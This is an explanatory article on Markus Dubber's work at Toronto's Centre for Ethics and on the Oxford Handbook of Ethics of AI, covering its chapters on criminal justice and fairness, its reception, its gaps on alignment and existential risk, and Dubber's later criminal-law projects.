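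In *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019), Brent Mittelstadt, who studies the ethics of data and AI at Oxford, argues that AI developers lack equivalents for all the features that support professional ethics in medicine. Doctors share the aim of protecting the patient's health and owe duties to the patient. They also have long-established norms, tested ways of putting principles into practice, and courts and professional bodies that can hold them to account. An engineer who decides that a product is unsafe may have no such norms or bodies to appeal to when an employer disagrees.

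In Dubber's defence, medicine had to build those institutions too, and a new profession could start by teaching its members to recognise an ethical problem. Mittelstadt himself suggests licensing the developers of high-risk AI, which would give professional duties some force. But licensing depends on legal rules, so this defence works only if professional ethics and law develop together. Dubber's theory of the state supports the same conclusion, because engineers who decide what is good for strangers, limited only by their consciences, are in much the same position as the householder in his account of police.

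### The Centre since 2022

Dubber's term as director ended in 2022. Sergio Tenenbaum, a philosopher who works on action and practical reason, became director on 1 July 2023, according to the University of Toronto Department of Philosophy's *New Roles for Faculty Members* (2023). On the same day, the philosopher William Paris took charge of the race project that Dubber had founded. The Centre for Ethics' current website still lists that project among its activities, but not the Ethics of AI Lab.

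The Centre's main AI project is now Algorithmic Bias in Canada. Karina Vold, a philosopher of AI at Toronto, founded it because few people who studied biased algorithms had a background in the philosophy of race. She leads it with Paris, Tenenbaum and Miron Clay-Gilmore, a postdoctoral fellow who studies predictive policing and counterinsurgency. In the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *When the algorithm is wrong*, Vold explains how a system can discriminate without any data on race. Mexican Americans in Los Angeles are concentrated in certain areas, partly because owners elsewhere once refused to rent or sell to them, so a system can predict a person's race from a postal code alone. The article also describes three Black Americans whom police wrongly accused after facial recognition software misidentified them, including Robert Williams, who spent 30 hours in custody.

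The project's sponsors include Chiefs of Ontario, which represents First Nations in the province, and an office of the telecommunications company TELUS. The project holds a talk at the Centre every second Wednesday during the academic year. In November 2025, Ishtiaque Ahmed spoke about AI across borders, according to IHPST's *Ethics in Translation* (2025). The Centre for Ethics has invited applications for the project's 2026–27 internships and fellowships.

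## The Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI and his work since, 2017–2026

The idea for a book came up within months of Dubber's first talks on AI at the Centre. Dubber, Pasquale and Das (2019) date the idea to late 2017 in their *Editors' Preface*, when the working title was *Handbook of Ethics of AI in Context*. They had dropped "in Context" by the summer of 2018, when they invited contributors. The Centre held a workshop for the book in March 2019, the editors signed the preface that August, and Oxford University Press published the online edition on 9 July 2020. The Handbook covers 44 topics in nearly 900 pages.

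Frank Pasquale, then a law professor at the University of Maryland, was already well known for *The Black Box Society* (2015), about the secret algorithms behind credit scores, search engines and finance. In *New Laws of Robotics*, published the same year as the Handbook, he argued that AI should assist professionals instead of replacing them and should never pass itself off as human. Sunit Das, the Toronto neurosurgeon who had spoken in the series, researched AI in medicine and knew the hospitals where doctors would use it. Dubber had edited several Oxford handbooks before, and he could also draw on the Centre's speakers. C4E Journal hosts an online companion to the book, which links recorded talks by at least nine contributors to their chapters.

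### What the editors meant by context

The editors kept the contextual approach after the word "contextual" had gone from the title, and they gave it four meanings. They wanted to study ethics together with law, regulation and policy, which also govern what people do with AI. Karen Yeung, Andrew Howes and Ganna Pogrebna do this in a chapter where they promise "an end to ethics washing", the practice of advertising ethical principles to look responsible or keep regulators away. They want human rights to guide how engineers design AI and how others oversee it. In an earlier contents list, still on a German bookseller's page for the *Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI* (Schweitzer Online, 2021), the chapter's title is blunter and says that industry self-regulation will not deliver ethical AI and that legal mandates are needed. Dubber had told the university's news service that he expected little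 from rules, so he was publishing people who disagreed with him. He also published Urs Gasser and Carolyn Schmitt on professional norms, the approach he preferred.

The editors also wanted to connect AI with related technologies, such as robotics and the analysis of very large data sets. Kiel Brennan-Marquez's chapter is about fair notice, the legal principle that people should be able to find out in advance what the state forbids. If officials rely on software that finds patterns in data, people may have no way of knowing beforehand what will count against them. Brennan-Marquez also gave a talk titled "'Fair Notice' in the Age of Big Data", and the chapter's title has "AI" in place of "Big Data", though the problem is much the same for both.

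A third aim was to bring in other disciplines from the start rather than leave the subject to computer scientists. The statisticians Benjamin Baer, Daniel Gilbert and Martin Wells examine definitions of fairness using diagrams in which arrows show what influences what. Researchers can use such a diagram to separate a direct effect of race on a loan decision from an indirect effect through the applicant's address.

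Finally, the editors invited criticism of everyone involved in AI, from venture capitalists and engineers to officials and the public. Pegah Moradi and Karen Levy consider whether machines will take people's jobs, and also whether employers will use AI to shift business risks onto the workers they keep. For example, a shop that uses software to predict how many customers will come in can send staff home unpaid on a slow afternoon.

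The book has five parts. Three chapters introduce the field, and four compare ethics with other ways of governing AI. The next fourteen deal with concepts and issues such as transparency, consent and responsibility. Thirteen more present perspectives from nine disciplines, including economics and anthropology, and from four regions: the Global South, East Asia, the Middle East and Europe. North America has no regional chapter, presumably because so much of the rest of the book is about it. The last ten chapters cover applications, including four on law that deal with criminal justice, immigration, fair notice and some basic questions. Two of the three editors were lawyers, and Oxford catalogues the book under law.

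### Barabas on criminal law

Chelsea Barabas, then at the MIT Media Lab, wrote the chapter closest to Dubber's field. The Centre posted a recording of her talk, *Beyond Accuracy and Bias* (Barabas, 2019), on 1 March 2019, and she published a longer version of the chapter, *Beyond Bias* (Barabas, 2020), in a Georgetown law journal. In the longer version, she observes that American criminal justice agencies are rapidly adopting data-driven tools, often labelled "artificial intelligence", to manage the risk of crime and answer accusations of discrimination. Critics have replied that the tools can reproduce or worsen the discrimination.

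She examines two ways in which people have tried to make the tools fair. One is to define fairness mathematically, which quickly exposes trade-offs. Suppose that police later re-arrest 50 out of 100 people in one group and 20 out of 100 in another. In both groups, a tool marks as high risk 60 percent of the people who are later re-arrested, and 60 percent of the people it marks are re-arrested. To do this, it marks 50 people in the first group, 20 of whom are not re-arrested, and 20 people in the second, 8 of whom are not. So among people who are never re-arrested, the tool wrongly marks 20 out of 50 in the first group, or 40 percent, and 8 out of 80 in the second, or 10 percent. A designer can even out those error rates, but then a high-risk mark will no longer indicate the same chance of re-arrest in both groups.

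The other approach is managerial. Agencies adopt standards for how accurate, transparent and valid a tool must be, and check it against them.

Barabas thinks both approaches define "bias" too narrowly. The figures of 50 and 20 in the example count arrests, which depend partly on where officers patrol and whom they stop. A tool could satisfy any mathematical definition of fairness and still treat the results of those decisions as facts about the people arrested. Her main question is whether predictive tools reflect and reinforce the punitive practices that produce unequal outcomes. She ends by calling for an abolitionist understanding of prisons and the institutions around them, one that doesn't take their existence for granted. Researchers who adopted it would try to solve different problems and look for what the existing data leave out.

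A judge who must decide this afternoon whether to jail someone before trial can't wait for that. If the alternative is a judge's unaided hunch, even a flawed tool may keep some people out of jail. Barabas's argument doesn't rule this out, but it does mean that a lower error rate can't settle whether the state should sort people by risk at all. Dubber had raised the same doubt about possession offences, his main example of police. He stops short of abolition, though, and keeps punishment as a last resort.

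Like Barabas, Safiya Umoja Noble found bias too small a subject. Her chapter is titled "Fairness and the Concept of 'Bias'" in the earlier contents list. She wrote the finished chapter with Matthew Le Bui, and they called it "We're Missing a Moral Framework of Justice in Artificial Intelligence".

### Dubber's part in the book

Dubber's contribution was editorial. The table of contents on the website Explore AI Ethics lists no chapter by any of the three editors, and his CV lists no article of his own on AI. He signed the preface jointly with Pasquale and Das. The main source for his personal views on the project is an interview for the university's Faculty of Arts and Science, which Zulak (2020) wrote up in *Centre for Ethics's Markus Dubber launches the 'Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI'*.

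He told Zulak that he liked Oxford handbooks because they let an editor "define the canon of the field and also shape it". An editor can include scholars whom nobody had thought of as central. He said some contributors hadn't considered themselves part of AI ethics when they started, but now they did. He found this handbook harder than his earlier ones because the ethics kept changing along with the technology.

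He hoped readers would not feel overwhelmed by the expertise in the book. "You don't need a degree in ethics to have an ethical view of anything," he said, and he thought each person should decide what role AI should play. That fits what he had been saying at the Centre since 2016, but it is a little odd given that he had just spoken of defining a canon, which is a list of authors people ought to read first. Many people also don't get to decide what role AI plays in their lives. Petra Molnar's chapter is about governments that use it to manage migrants, and a visa applicant can have a good ethical view of such a system without having any say in its use. Ifeoma Ajunwa and Rachel Schlund write about algorithms that organise people's work.

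The book's online companion is a free annotated bibliography with a section for every chapter. Undergraduand graduate students from the Centre's AI course compiled it with research assistants and students from the Ethics of AI Lab. It had more than 800 entries, each with a short summary, at its launch in 2020 and more than 900 by June 2022. Dubber said that, as far as he knew, it was the only one of its kind.

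The later additions kept the book up to date for a while. In *Part I. Introduction & Overview* (C4E Journal), the students summarise a 2022 article by Jeremias Adams-Prassl on weaknesses in the EU's proposed AI Act, which didn't exist when the Handbook came out. They also include work on AI safety, which has no chapter of its own in the book. In a 2019 paper they list, Amanda Askell and colleagues argue that neither the market nor regulators give AI companies enough reason to develop the technology responsibly. They treat this as a collective action problem, in which each company would be better off if all were careful but none wants to be careful alone. The latest update listed on the companion page is from June 2022, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

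### Reception

The philosopher Fabio Tollon reviewed the Handbook for the journal *Prometheus* in 2021. In a passage quoted by the bookseller Schweitzer Online, he says that anything written on the ethics of AI is likely to be out of date by the time it appears. He considers this book an exception, thanks to the editors' acumen, and expects it to "remain relevant". Booksellers choose flattering passages, so the quotation is weak evidence of how a critical reader would judge the book's 44 chapters.

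Some chapters drew attention individually, a few before the book was published. According to C4E Journal, a September 2019 article in *Nature* cited the draft chapter on medicine and public health by Alessandro Blasimme and Effy Vayena. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021) included a summary of Chinmayi Arun's chapter on the Global South. At Georgetown, Alexa Anderson responded to the longer version of Barabas's chapter in *Reaction to: "Beyond Bias"* (2021) and described its abolitionism as a framework of first principles.

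The most obvious criticism of *The Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI* (2020), edited by Dubber, Pasquale and Das, is that it doesn't make clear where its subject ends. Its own abstract refers to the "at times exasperating vagueness of the boundaries" of AI ethics and offers the variety of topics as an illustration. In the preface, the editors defend an "inclusive and flexible" idea of AI, which they take to range from particular uses of machine learning to the possibility of conscious machines with rights and duties.

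This breadth let them include migration, sexuality and the design of cities, which a stricter definition might have excluded. The drawback is that "AI" in one chapter may have almost nothing in common with "AI" in the next. A court's risk score can be a fairly simple statistical formula. Whether it is fair to defendants is a separate question from whether a conscious robot would be a person, and progress on one doesn't help much with the other. Barabas seems to have had doubts about the label, since she writes of tools "branded" as AI.

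### Machine minds and advanced AI

The Handbook is stronger on people's possible obligations to machines than on what very capable machines might do to people. John Basl and Joseph Bowen discuss whether an AI could hold moral rights. Mark Kingwell, who had spoken at the Centre about respect for artificial beings, asks whether sentient AIs would be persons. Cody Turner and Susan Schneider consider whether someone could merge with AI through radical changes to the brain and still be the same person.

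Other contributors had already taken positions on the status of machines. Joanna Bryson, who wrote the opening chapter, and two colleagues argued in 2017 that giving AI systems legal personhood is morally unnecessary and would make it hard to hold anyone to account when those systems violate people's rights. David Gunkel, who wrote the chapter on philosophy, examined four standard positions on robot rights in a 2018 book and rejected them all in favour of another way of framing the question.

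No chapter is mainly about value alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend, or about the risk that AI could destroy or permanently disempower humanity. Both subjects had a substantial literature by 2018, when the editors were inviting contributors, so the book's age doesn't explain the gap. Symons (2025), in *Social and Political Aspects of the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, reviews a rival collection from the same publisher and year, S. Matthew Liao's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. Liao's book has only seventeen essays, but one of its four sections is about the long-term impact of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

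Later reference works cover some of what the Handbook leaves out. *The Oxford Handbook of Digital Ethics* (2023) has chapters on value alignment and on AI and existential risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* is free and includes a section on superintelligence. On Dubber's own subject, Oxford has accepted *The Oxford Handbook of AI and Criminal Justice* (Garrett, 2027) for publication. The Ethics of AI Handbook doesn't cover ChatGPT and its successors or the laws governments have passed since, so readers need the reports AI companies publish on their models and the statutes themselves.

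### Back to criminal law

Since he stepped down as director in 2022, Dubber has worked mainly on criminal law. In 2023 he launched *Modern Criminal Law Review*, which the University of Toronto describes as a global multimedia platform, with an editorial team from more than fifteen countries. He has been starting journals since the Buffalo one in the 1990s.

He also served on the committee that drafted the 8 March Principles, which the International Commission of Jurists, an organisation of judges and lawyers that promotes human rights, published in 2023. Several United Nations bodies collaborated on them, including the human rights office and the World Health Organization. The principles set limits on criminal laws about sex, reproduction, drug use, HIV, homelessness and poverty. Dubber had been writing about some of these laws, such as those on drug possession and vagrancy, for twenty years.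 The committee's principles differ from his own theory, however. They rely heavily on the idea that the state may punish only conduct that causes or threatens substantial harm, whereas Dubber starts from personal autonomy.

Dubber's work has also appeared in translation. *The Dual Penal State* came out in German in 2022 and in Spanish in 2024, and a Portuguese edition is in preparation. The 2025 essay on New Legal Science has appeared in German and Italian law journals, each time with a commentary by another scholar. Renmin University's press in Beijing published the Handbook in Chinese in 2024, and an Athens publisher is preparing a Greek edition.

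The selected publications on Dubber's university profile run to 2025, but the only recent ones on AI are translations of the Handbook. The profile still includes Ethics of AI in Context among his projects, though it lists no article, lecture or interview on AI since 2022. His published opinions on AI therefore date from before ChatGPT, and nothing on the profile indicates whether it changed his mind about rules.
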